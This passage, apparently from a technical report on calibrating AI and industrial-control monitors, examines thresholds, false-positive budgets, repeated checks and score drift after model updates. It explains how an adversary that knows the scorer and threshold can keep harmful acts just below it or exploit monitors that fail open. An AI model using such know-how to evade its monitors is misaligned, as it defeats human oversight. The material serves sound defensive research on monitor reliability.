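The team simulated a small plant with a false-alarm rate of 5% and measured how far each attack could push it from its normal state. Zero-alarm attacks did the most damage when they kept the score exactly at the threshold, as in the noiseless example. The damage from hidden attacks had no upper limit, because the threshold controls how often scores exceed it but not by how much. The attacker could make 5% of readings as extreme as they liked, although in the simulations the damage grew clearly only when those readings scored 10 or 100 times the threshold. Hidden attacks work only if operators dismiss the alarms as noise. If someone investigated every alarm properly, the first extreme reading would probably end the attack.

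A stronger guarantee about false alarms requires a higher threshold, which lets an attacker alter the readings more without raising an alarm. The usual threshold formula assumes normally distributed noise, and the real false-alarm rate can be much higher if that assumption is wrong. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) derives a threshold that keeps the rate within a chosen limit for any noise with zero mean and known variances and correlations. With p sensor readings and a false-alarm limit of A, the threshold is p/A. For two readings and a 5% limit, that is 40, compared with about 6 under the normal assumption. The score is a squared distance, so the attacker can shift the readings about 2.6 times as far at every step without an alarm.

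### Measuring the damage instead of the detection rate

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, show that a good test record can mislead. They ran attacks on a room-sized water treatment plant that adds acid to control the water's pH. In one attack they faked a high pH reading so that the plant kept adding acid, and in another they left the acid pump running while it showed as off. The better of their two tests detected both of these and several random attacks, a detection rate of 100%.

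They then assumed an attacker who knows the plant model, the test and the threshold. This attacker drove the pH below 5 without triggering an alarm, even though the detector used a linear plant model, the kind that had just performed so well. Water that acidic damages the plant's filter membranes and pipes.

An attacker like this is, by definition, never detected at any threshold, so plotting detection rate against false alarms is uninformative. Urbina and colleagues instead plot the expected time between false alarms on the horizontal axis, estimating it by running the plant without attacks and counting alarms. The vertical axis is the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause, which they find by searching for the most damaging attack that keeps the score within each threshold. One detector is better than another if, for the same time between false alarms,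 it limits an undetected attacker to a smaller deviation per unit of time. The table of budgets above is a small version of this curve, with the false-positive rate in place of the time between false alarms.

The curve separates detectors that the first test couldn't. The attacker needed more than five minutes to get the pH below 5 with the best of three plant models, and less than three minutes with the other two. None of the models could prevent this if the attacker had enough time.

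In another part of the plant, the attacker reported a tank's water level as lower than it was, which kept the inlet valve open too long. The tank overflows if the real level rises 0.3 metres above the reported one. When the detector checked each reading separately, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. A test that added up deviations over time prevented the spill while raising one false alarm every 170 minutes.

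### What the adversary has to know

These attackers know the scorer, the threshold and their own score. Real attackers may not know all three, and how much this helps the defender depends on which they don't know.

An adversary that doesn't know what the scorer responds to can't look for harmful acts with low scores, so it will choose by harm alone. Average detection on a realistic test set then becomes a fair guide again. In the normal example, an adversary that ignored the monitor and chose an act of harm 4 would get an average harm of 0.19 past it, instead of 1.26. The IRS relied on this ignorance in the 1980s. According to Caltech, it scored returns with a secret formula built from about 50,000 random audits every two or three years.

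Keeping only the threshold secret helps less than noise in the scores. Suppose the adversary can predict its score exactly but believes the threshold is distributed around 2.33 with a standard deviation of 1. The calculation is the same as for noisy scores, so it chooses an act of harm 1.9. If the threshold really is 2.33, that act escapes detection every time, and secrecy reduces the loss only from 2.33 to 1.9. The loss would fall to 1.26 if the operator actually randomised the threshold to match the adversary's belief. Secrecy works much better against an adversary that fears being caught. With a penalty of 10 for being caught, the same uncertainty lowers the harm it chooses to 0.6.

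An adversary's uncertainty about its own score has a similar effect, and it can arise without any effort by the defender. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who falsifies a sensor reading knows exactly how it will score, while one who tampers with equipment such as a generator has to guess how the grid will respond, which depends partly on how much electricity customers use in the next few seconds. They expect the second attacker to hold back to allow for this uncertainty. In the normal example, if the score and the threshold are both uncertain, each with a standard deviation of 1, an adversary with a penalty of 10 does best by avoiding harmful actions entirely.

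Adversaries can also learn about checks in ordinary ways. Avenhaus writes that in 1997 Munich's ticket inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost, partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognise them before a check.

### Whether a low score rules out serious harm

The exploitable gap would matter little if nobody could do serious harm while keeping a low score. The normal example partly meets this condition, since each unit of harm adds one unit to the average score. If each unit of harm added two units, the largest expected undetected harm would fall by half, to 0.63. If harm added nothing to the score, that harm would be limited only by the worst act available.

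In some systems, an adversary can't do more harm without raising its suspicion score. Employers report wages to the tax authority separately, so anyone who understates them is certain to be caught, and Caltech notes that gaming the system becomes futile. Physical laws can limit an attacker in a plant in a similar way, because an attacker who has to imitate normal behaviour can't stray far from it. Urbina and colleagues simulated an attack on the frequency of a power grid whose controller corrects accumulated errors. To stay undetected, the attacker had to reduce its interference to zero, and the frequency returned to normal.

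The same study describes several limits to this protection. The frequency can still jump before the controller corrects it, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 hertz can irreparably damage generators. In the water tank example, each false reading deviated only slightly, but the deviations accumulated until the tank overflowed. An attacker who controls every sensor and piece of equipment can report exactly what the detector expects while driving the plant into any state.

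A defender relying on this argument therefore has to show that no available act is both seriously harmful and low-scoring, and a high average detection rate isn't enough to show that. The argument already has counterexamples for AI monitors. Some of the requests that scored below 1% thresholds in the previous section drew answers that independent graders judged harmful.

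## How few honest samples and repeated checks raise the threshold

The worked examples so far assume that the operator knows exactly where the top 1% of honest scores begins. In practice the operator has to estimate that point from a sample, and 1,000 honest outputs contain only about ten scores from the top 1%. An operator who wants to be sure of staying within the false-positive budget sets the threshold higher to allow for estimation error. If the monitor checks an agent many times per run, the operator has to raise the threshold again. Both increases leave more harmful outputs below the threshold.

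### The true rate behind a sampled threshold

Suppose the operator scores m honest outputs and puts the threshold at the rth highest score. Let q be the share of all honest outputs, including future ones, that score above it. The operator never observes q, but its distribution over possible samples is known. Replace each score by the share of honest outputs that score higher. If there are no ties, these shares are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The rth highest score then corresponds to the rth smallest of m uniform random numbers, which gives

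q ~ Beta(r, m − r + 1)

with a mean of r/(m + 1). This requires the m outputs to be independent draws from the same source as later outputs, and the operator must not have trained the monitor on them.

The same result follows from counting. The true rate exceeds a budget α exactly when fewer than r of the m scores fall in the top α of the honest distribution, so

P(q > α) = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0 to r − 1

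With 10,000 honest outputs and the threshold at the 100th highest score, the true false-positive rate lies between 0.8% and 1.2% in 95% of samples. That range widens to 0.5–1.7% with 1,000 outputs and the threshold at the tenth highest score, and to 0.03–3.6% with 100 outputs and the threshold at the highest score.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the true rate as α(1 − α)/(m + 2) when r equals α(m + 1), so halving the typical error requires about four times as many outputs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. With that many examples, the standard deviation of the true rate is about a tenth of a 10% budget, which is reasonable, but it is almost a third of a 1% budget and as large as a 0.1% budget.

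The usual rule, which flags a share α of the sample, therefore has an actual false-positive rate above α about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, drew 1,000 data sets from known normal distributions and set a 5% threshold on each. Only about half of the thresholds kept the actual false-positive rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

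### The minimum sample and the cost of caution

Tong and colleagues propose choosing the lowest threshold for which the chance of breaking the budget is at most some small δ. In the notation above, that means the largest r with P(q > α) ≤ δ. The most cautious choice within the sample is r = 1, the highest honest score, for which the sum reduces to (1 − α)ᵐ. Any guarantee of this kind therefore needs

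m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

To be 95% confident of staying within a false-positive budget, an operator needs at least 59 honest outputs for a 5% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer, even a threshold set at the highest score in the sample has more than a 5% chance of exceeding the budget. The operator would then have to assume a shape for the upper tail of the scores, collect more data or accept less confidence.

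Using the minimum sample provides a guarantee but greatly reduces detection. The table uses the earlier normal example with a harmful mean of 3, where an exact 1% threshold catches 75%.

| Honest outputs | Rank under the usual 1% rule | Rank at 95% confidence | Median true false-positive rate | Detection at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 2nd | 1st | 0.23% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 10th | 5th | 0.47% | 66% |
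| 10,000 | 100th | 84th | 0.84% | 73% |

With 299 outputs, the result also depends heavily on luck. In nine samples out of ten, setting the threshold at the highest honest score gives a detection rate between 28% and 75%, and the operator can't tell from the honest scores where in that range it falls. At the median threshold of 2.83, the adversary who knows the cutoff can expect to get a harm of about 1.62 past the monitor, compared with 1.26 at the exact 1% threshold. For the 620 honest runs that Ben-Levi and colleagues used, the cautious rule would move a 5% threshold from the 31st highest score to the 22nd, and a 1% threshold from the sixth to the second.

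An operator who worries more about misses can choose to be cautious in the other direction. With 1,000 honest outputs, the operator could ask for 95% confidence that the threshold is no higher than the true 1% point. The threshold would then be the 16th highest score instead of the fifth, with an average false-positive rate of 1.6%.

Mislabelled data can raise the threshold further. Any harmful outputs mistakenly included in the calibration set are likely to have some of its highest scores. In a sample of 299, one unnoticed harmful output can set the threshold by itself. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the rule of Tong and colleagues becomes too conservative when labels are noisy, and corrects for this by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold.

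### Control on average and with high probability

Conformal methods set cutoffs from the ranks of calibration scores, without assuming a particular distribution. Schirmer and colleagues use one of them, conformal risk control, to set alarm thresholds for language models. For a threshold t, let R̂(t) be the share of n honest calibration runs that it flags. They choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

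(n / (n + 1)) × R̂(t) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

This amounts to adding one imaginary false alarm to the count. With 10,000 honest runs and a 1% budget, the threshold can flag at most 99 of them instead of 100. The true false-positive rate is then at most 1% on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn.

An average guarantee needs fewer honest runs than a high-probability one, 99 instead of 299 for a 1% budget, but it only weakly limits the false-positive rate for the particular calibration set the operator has. With 99 runs, the true rate has a 37% chance of being above 1% and a 5% chance of being above 3%. The average rate can also fall well below the budget, because the threshold has to be set at a whole-number rank among the honest scores. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the size of this shortfall, which can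 approach 1/(n + 1) for n honest runs. With 198 runs and a 1% budget, the rule uses the highest score, and the average false-positive rate is 0.5%, half the budget.

Schirmer and colleagues' second method requires P(true rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, the same kind of guarantee as in the previous section. It calculates an upper confidence limit for the false-alarm rate at each threshold and picks the most sensitive threshold whose limit is at most α.

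The choice of confidence limit affects how many honest outputs the operator needs. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives a simple recipe requiring well over −ln δ / (2α²) examples, which is about 15,000 for a 1% budget at 95% confidence. Its version based on exact binomial probabilities lowers the minimum to 299. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found a similar effect in deciding when a model should withhold an answer. Across 716 combinations of model, data, score and error target, three confidence limits certified 51, 72 and 80 at strict targets.

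Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on step-by-step solutions to maths problems and on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers. Both methods kept false alarms within their guaranteed limits, and in the maths test the average method caught more wrong solutions, as expected from its lower threshold. The quality of the score also had a large effect. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions when the score came from a model trained to grade mathematical steps, but only around half when it came from the answering model's own confidence in its words.

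The team can also guarantee a maximum miss rate by applying the same formula to harmful runs. This guarantee covers only harmful runs like those in the calibration set, so the team again faces the difficulty of finding representative examples.

### Alarms per step and per run

An agent may take dozens of steps in one run, and a monitor that checks each step has that many chances to raise a false alarm. If every honest step has a probability p of being flagged and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

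1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step of an honest run independently has a false-alarm probability p of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without independence, the rate for a run of n steps can be anywhere from p to np, capped at 100%. It is p when the false alarms at every step fall in the same runs, which might happen if a few honest tasks look suspicious from start to finish. The rate for runs depends on how the alarms are grouped, so testing more individual steps doesn't help to find it.

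To keep false alarms to 1% of runs when steps are independent, the operator has to set a much smaller budget for each step:

| Steps per run | Budget per step | Threshold | Detection of one harmful step with mean 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 24% |

A run with several harmful steps gives the monitor more chances to catch one. At the ten-step threshold, it catches at least one of two such steps 71% of the time and at least one of three 85% of the time. An adversary that can do its harm in a single step gives the monitor only one chance and benefits from the higher threshold. The worst-case undetected harm in the normal example rises from 1.26 to 1.81, the value found earlier for a 0.1% budget.

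Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on the highest score in each honest run, which requires no assumption about dependence between steps. If suspicious steps cluster in a few honest runs, the threshold stays lower than the table suggests. However, each run then counts as only one calibration sample, so a 1% budget at 95% confidence requires 299 honest runs, however many steps they contain.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this method with a monitor that predicts when an agent will fail its task. They set the threshold to flag at most 10% of successful runs. On τ²-Bench, a collection of customer-service tasks, the monitor flagged between 10.8% and 13.1% of successful test runs across six settings for how far ahead it predicted. Chance can explain most of the excess, since 718 calibration runs and 718 test runs give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The six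 rates also come from the same runs, so they are far from independent evidence of a problem.

A monitor can combine evidence from several steps instead of reacting only to the highest score. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from healthy runs to predict the next step and keeps a running total of its prediction errors. Small errors that persist can then trigger an alarm even if no single error is large enough to.

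In the normal example, with ten independent steps and a 1% false-positive budget for the whole run, the better rule depends on how the harm is spread across steps. If every step is mildly harmful, with a mean score of 1, a threshold on the sum of the scores catches 80% of runs, and a threshold on the highest score catches 17%. If one step has a mean of 3 and the others are honest, the sum catches only 8%, while the highest score catches about 46%. An adversary who knows which rule is in use can choose the pattern it catches less often.

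Another approach keeps the guarantee at any run length. The monitor calculates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. In a successful run, this ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. Estimating the ratio requires failing runs as well as successful ones. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, such a monitor exceeded its 5% and 10% false-alarm limits on solutions by one of the two models they studied.

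### Ties and coarse scores

Tied scores can leave part of the false-positive budget unused. The Beta bound still holds with ties if the monitor flags only scores strictly above the chosen calibration score, but the true false-positive rate can then be much lower than the bound, which also lowers the detection rate.

In the worst case, the monitor never raises an alarm. Huang and colleagues trained 48 simpler monitors that assigned each run to one of at most 64 states, with one risk score per state. With a 10% budget, 25 of them flagged no test runs, because successful calibration runs had reached the highest-risk state so often that flagging it would have exceeded the budget. A rounding error initially hid part of the problem. The team set each threshold just above a tied score, but lower-precision arithmetic erased the difference, so the tied runs triggered alarms.

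Language-model judges often give tied scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) asked models to rate both answers in a pair from 1 to 5. Another model had already chosen the answer it preferred in each pair. Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and at least an equal score in 92.6%, so about 42% of pairs were tied. These ratings measured quality rather than suspicion, but an operator using a suspicion score with only five values would have just as few thresholds to choose from.

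Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives a finer scale than taking the most likely score. If the judge gives 60% probability to a 3 and 40% to a 4, the score is 3.4 instead of 3. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that such continuous scores outperform discrete ones, partly because taking the most likely score often produces ties.

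### Four tests with thresholds fixed in advance

Gao tested monitors on four tasks: recognising high-stakes requests, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, predicting whether an agent would obey instructions planted by an attacker, and predicting whether a browser agent would fail. Gao used the Beta bound to set thresholds at 95% confidence for budgets of 5% and 10%, calibrated them on data separate from the monitors' training data, and kept them fixed during the test. "Honest" here means the negative cases for each task, such as requests that the model doesn't refuse.

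For each task, Gao compared a monitor that used visible information, one that used a model's activations and one that combined the two. The combined monitors had these results:

| Task | Honest units for calibration | AUROC | False-positive and detection rates, 5% budget | False-positive and detection rates, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.96 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
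| Refusals | 372 | 0.93 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| Browser failures | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

With only 69 honest requests in the first task, the 5% threshold had to be set at the highest score among them, and the monitor's false-positive rate on the test data was about an eighth of the 5% allowed. In the refusal task, Gao also compared ordinary and cautious thresholds using the activation monitor. At the 10% budget, the ordinary threshold caught 81% of refusals with a false-positive rate of 11.4%, and the cautious one caught 78% with a rate of 8.7%. At the 5% budget, even the ordinary threshold caught only 75%, so most of those misses came from overlapping scores, and a larger calibration set would not have prevented them.

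Gao also trained a monitor for the refusal task to do well at false-positive rates of 10% or less. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%. Both experiments were exploratory, and Gao ran them after seeing the test results.

The task with planted instructions used AgentDojo, a test environment where an agent reads a tool result containing an attacker's command. The agent tried each case ten times, and the monitor scored the first request the agent made after reading the command. Gao calibrated the threshold on the highest score among the safe attempts at each case, so a case counted as a false alarm if even one safe attempt raised an alarm.

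One secondary monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts. It caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at its 5% threshold and four at its 10% threshold.

The main monitors for this task, by contrast, raised too many false alarms at the 10% budget. The one based on activations alone flagged 14 of 75 cases with a safe attempt, or 18.7%, and the other two flagged 15, or 20.0%. The Beta bound had put the false alarm rate at no more than 8.9% with 95% confidence. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the bound does not account for such a difference, however many honest cases the operator collects.

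Gao recalculated the results for fewer attempts per case. At the 5% budget, the monitor based on visible information caught 36% of unsafe cases with one attempt, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. This decline fits the expected effect of repeated checks, but the evidence is weak. The one-attempt figure comes from just 14 unsafe cases, and other choices of a single attempt gave detection rates as low as 5%.

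The browser task had only 23 independent honest units, fewer than the 59 needed for a 5% budget or the 29 needed for a 10% budget, so Gao set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, but Gao declined to count that as a false-positive rate of zero.

Gao planned only the AgentDojo and browser tests before seeing any results, and both used a single model with seven billion parameters. Both also fell short of their minimum sizes, with 38 unsafe cases instead of 40 and 28 honest browser units instead of 29. AgentDojo covered one kind of attack, and none of the four tests included an adversary who adapted to the monitor. The study is therefore better evidence that a monitor can have a high AUROC and an unusable threshold than it is of how often this happens.

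## How changes in honest scores move the operating point

A calibration set records how honest outputs scored when the operator collected them. Honest scores can change afterwards, which is called drift. If the threshold stays fixed, drift moves the false-positive rate away from its budget. It often changes the detection rate too, so it can widen the exploitable gap even if no one changes the monitor.

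### Sources of drift

The monitored model can change when developers release a new version, fine-tune it for a customer, or compress it to run more cheaply. A probe reads the model's activations, so after an update it can give a different score to the same request. A text classifier that reads only requests gives the same scores as before, but one that reads answers may not, because the updated model writes differently.

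The scorer may also change. OpenAI runs a free moderation service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for categories such as violence, and developers can set their own thresholds on these scores. OpenAI says in its guide to the service that it plans to upgrade the model continuously, so policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced one such upgrade, with scores calibrated to reflect how likely the content is to belong to each category. A threshold chosen for the old scores could not be relied on to flag the same content with the new ones.

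In the forum post *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, the developer adharbertwork described a system that checked a few thousand items a day with custom thresholds. The old model flagged about 10 a day, and the new one flagged about 1,000. This is one user's account, and nobody checked how many of the extra flags were mistaken, but a hundredfold rise is hard to explain by better detection.

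Finally, the mix of honest requests may change even if each request's score stays the same. The Gemini probe described earlier flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of honest cybersecurity questions. If 5% of honest traffic consists of such questions, the overall false-positive rate is 1.0%. If a security company signs up and the share rises to 25%, the rate becomes 2.2%. Real differences between user populations can be larger. Karne's thresholds, set at a 1% false-positive rate on WildChat, flagged up to 3.6% of LMSYS prompts.

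### Failing closed and failing open

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) say that a monitor fails closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles, so it interrupts many more honest users than intended. It fails open when the rate falls to half or less, so it is more permissive than intended.

In the normal example, if honest scores rise by 0.5, the threshold of 2.33 is 1.83 standard deviations above their mean, and the false-positive rate goes from 1% to 3.4%. If they fall by 0.5, the threshold is 2.83 standard deviations above their mean, and the rate drops to 0.24%. A rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation doubles the rate, and a fall of the same size halves it.

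An update to the model or the scorer tends to move harmful scores in the same direction as honest ones. The table shows what happens if both move by the same amount. The last column gives the expected undetected harm for the adversary from earlier who knows the cutoff and faces no penalty for being caught.

| Change in all scores | False-positive rate | Detection, harmful mean originally 3 | Expected undetected harm |
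|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.66 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 75% | 1.26 |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 1.62 |
| −1.0 | 0.04% | 37% | 1.99 |

The AUROC is 0.98 in every row, because moving all the scores together doesn't change which output scores above which.

Failing open is therefore the direct danger. It is also easier to overlook than failing closed, because honest users don't complain when a monitor interrupts them less often. An operator who sees flags fall from 100 to 24 per 10,000 outputs could easily mistake the drop for an improvement.

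A monitor that fails closed catches more harmful outputs at first, but the operator comes under pressure to raise the threshold. After a rise of 0.5 in all scores, moving the threshold from 2.33 to 2.83 would restore the original flag rates of 1% for honest outputs and 75% for harmful ones. An operator guided by complaints might go on to 3.33, and the monitor would then flag 0.24% of honest outputs and 57% of harmful ones, as if it had failed open. The developer who used OpenAI's new moderation model reported raising the thresholds repeatedly and still getting too many flags. Another user suggested acting only on content that OpenAI flagged and that also exceeded the custom threshold, but warned that this might let through content that OpenAI had flagged.

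A change in the mix of honest work doesn't change any individual output's score, so the monitor still catches the same harmful outputs at the same threshold. If the cybersecurity questions disappeared from the Gemini example, the false-positive rate would fall from 1.0% to 0.7% with no loss of detection. The danger is again in the operator's response, because raising the threshold to avoid extra false positives from an influx of security researchers would let more attacks through.

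An operator can't always recognise drift from the flag rate on live traffic. In the normal example, a rise from 1% to 3.4% could mean that honest scores have gone up by 0.5, or that they are unchanged and about 3% of traffic is now harmful. After an update, the operator can distinguish these cases by running the same stored honest outputs through the old and new versions.

Smaller false-positive budgets, which operators choose to avoid bothering honest users, are also more sensitive to drift in honest scores. A rise of 0.5 in honest scores multiplies the false-positive rate by 2.5 at a 5% budget, by 3.4 at 1% and by 4.8 at 0.1%.

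### Frozen thresholds after 16 public updates

Shire and Kim measured how far real model updates move the operating point. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts from a model's activations, averaged over tokens. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model version, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new version. They used the same prompts for both versions, so a change in the mix of honest work couldn't affect the results.

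The team tested 16 updates to openly available models with up to nine billion parameters. They ran two of the updates on two sets of prompts and the rest on one, which gave 18 cells, each pairing an update with a prompt set. The prompts came from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, two public collections labelled by harmfulness. Every cell used five probes trained on different samples. To reduce the effect of sampling error on the threshold, the team redrew the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

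The first phase covered seven updates in nine cells. Six updates turned a base model, trained only to continue text, into one trained to follow instructions, and the seventh went from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. At the 1% threshold, eight of the nine cells failed closed and one stayed within a factor of two. The second phase covered nine updates, of which four were new releases of instruction-following models and five were single stages of training. Two cells failed closed, one failed open and six stayed within a factor of two.

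Some of the results were:

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Detection before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, base models | × 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | × 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
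| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | × 1.03 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The first row shows the largest rise in the share of honest prompts flagged, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The factor of 17.4 is an average over the 1,000 splits, so it differs from the ratio of the two averages.) The AUROC in that cell fell by 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in any other cell. An operator who tested the probe's ranking after the update would have found it almost as good as before, while the deployed monitor was flagging about one honest prompt in seven.

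The monitor did worse on harmless prompts that sound harmful. For a probe on a layer near the middle of the same Mistral model, the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the monitor flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

The last row shows the only cell that failed open. It closely matches the normal example, where a fall of one standard deviation lowers detection from 75% to 37%. Detection rose in all ten cells that failed closed, but it doesn't always follow the false-positive rate. The update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 left the false-positive rate almost unchanged but lowered detection by nearly five percentage points, and no test on honest prompts could have revealed that loss.

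The ten failures are less firmly established than the count suggests. In four of them, the range of results across the 1,000 splits included increases smaller than a doubling. Shire and Kim also compared each threshold's error after the update with its error before the update, which came from setting the threshold on a limited sample. At the 1% budget, the error was clearly larger after the update for only two of the seven updates they tested on Aegis, those to Mistral and Gemma 2. At 5%, where sampling error is relatively smaller, it was clearly larger for six of the seven.

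By the factor-of-two rule, however, fewer cells failed at a 5% budget. Five failed closed, one failed open, and 12 stayed within the limits. This matches the normal example, in which the same drift produces a smaller relative change at a larger budget.

### Why the two phases can't be compared directly

Shire and Kim warn against concluding that turning a base model into an instruction-following one disrupts thresholds while later updates mostly don't. The two phases of their study differed in more than the kind of update. In the first phase, they gave both versions of each model the bare prompt. In the second, they placed the prompt inside each instruct model's chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's message, and averaged activations over the user's message only. The second phase also used more benign prompts for calibration and only one of the two data sets. They chose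 the updates in the second phase by a rule fixed in advance, but had no such rule for the first.

In both cells that failed closed in the second phase, the text around the user's message changed along with the model. One update added a default system message, and the other switched from bare text to a chat template. The results can't separate the effect of this text from the effect of the new weights.

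The direction of failure can depend on where the probe reads the model. When the team repeated the second phase with probes on the last token of the template, three of the nine updates failed open and none failed closed. The update from Llama 3 Instruct to Llama 3.1 Instruct more than doubled the false-positive rate with the averaged probe but halved it with the last-token probe. The repeat also used newly selected layers, so token position may not fully explain the difference. Still, the repeat gives reason not to assume that a new update will fail closed just because failing closed was common in the main results.

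Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves, which allowed a cleaner comparison between kinds of training data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After 25 steps of training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety examples, it was 21 times its target. More training didn't make the drift worse.

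They think safety training moves ordinary prompts toward the side the probe classifies as harmful. If so, making a model safer can cause its monitor to fail closed. The evidence comes from one training run per data set, on one model.

### The two-moment model and the rate check

Two numbers account for most of the drift that Shire and Kim measured: the mean of the benign scores and their standard deviation. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. The two-moment model takes each benign prompt's old score x and converts it to

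x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The model estimates the new false-positive rate as the share of converted scores at or above the threshold. The formula shifts and stretches the old distribution but preserves its shape, including any long upper tail.

The false-positive rate depends on both the mean and the standard deviation of the honest scores. In the normal example, a rise of 0.3 in the mean alone increases the rate from 1% to 2.1%, and a 20% increase in the standard deviation alone increases it to 2.6%. Both changes together increase it to 4.6%.

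Before scoring the second phase, the team registered a prediction that the model would come within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in at least 80% of cases. The full model did so in 90.5% of 63 cases (seven layers for each of the nine updates), and a version that allowed only the mean to move did so in 73.0%. Many of these cases were easy because the rate had hardly changed. Among the 22 cases where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model succeeded in 77.3% and the mean-only version in 40.9%.

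The model explains drift and doesn't forecast it, since it needs the scores after the update, and it uses the same benign prompts on which the team measured the false-positive rate. To get a test that an operator could use, the team calculated the means and standard deviations from the stored calibration prompts and checked the result on other prompts. The test compares two normal tails at the frozen threshold T:

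G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

It raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the normal example, raising all honest scores by 0.5 gives G = 3.4, and lowering them by 0.5 gives G = 0.24. The operator needs the stored honest prompts and the updated model but no new labels.

The team tried this rate check on the nine cells of the first phase, using every second layer of each model, which made 156 cases. On average, the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved in about 103 of them. The checks performed as follows:

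| Check after the update | Cases of doubling or halving that it flags | Other cases that it clears |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Rate check, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule missed almost all the failures. The general test, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, found more failures than G did but also flagged nearly half of the harmless updates, because it reacts to changes anywhere in the distribution, including far below the threshold.

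Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the rate check. The formula for G uses all 1,000 scores, not just the ten or so near the threshold, which should make it steadier, but it assumes a normal tail. The reliability of both methods varied between updates. For Qwen2.5, there were few failures, and the rate check caught only about a third of them.

The rate check uses only honest scores. Shire and Kim found that an attacker who controls an update can sometimes lower detection for one category of harm without triggering either this check or the AUROC rule.

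### Quantisation and fine-tuning

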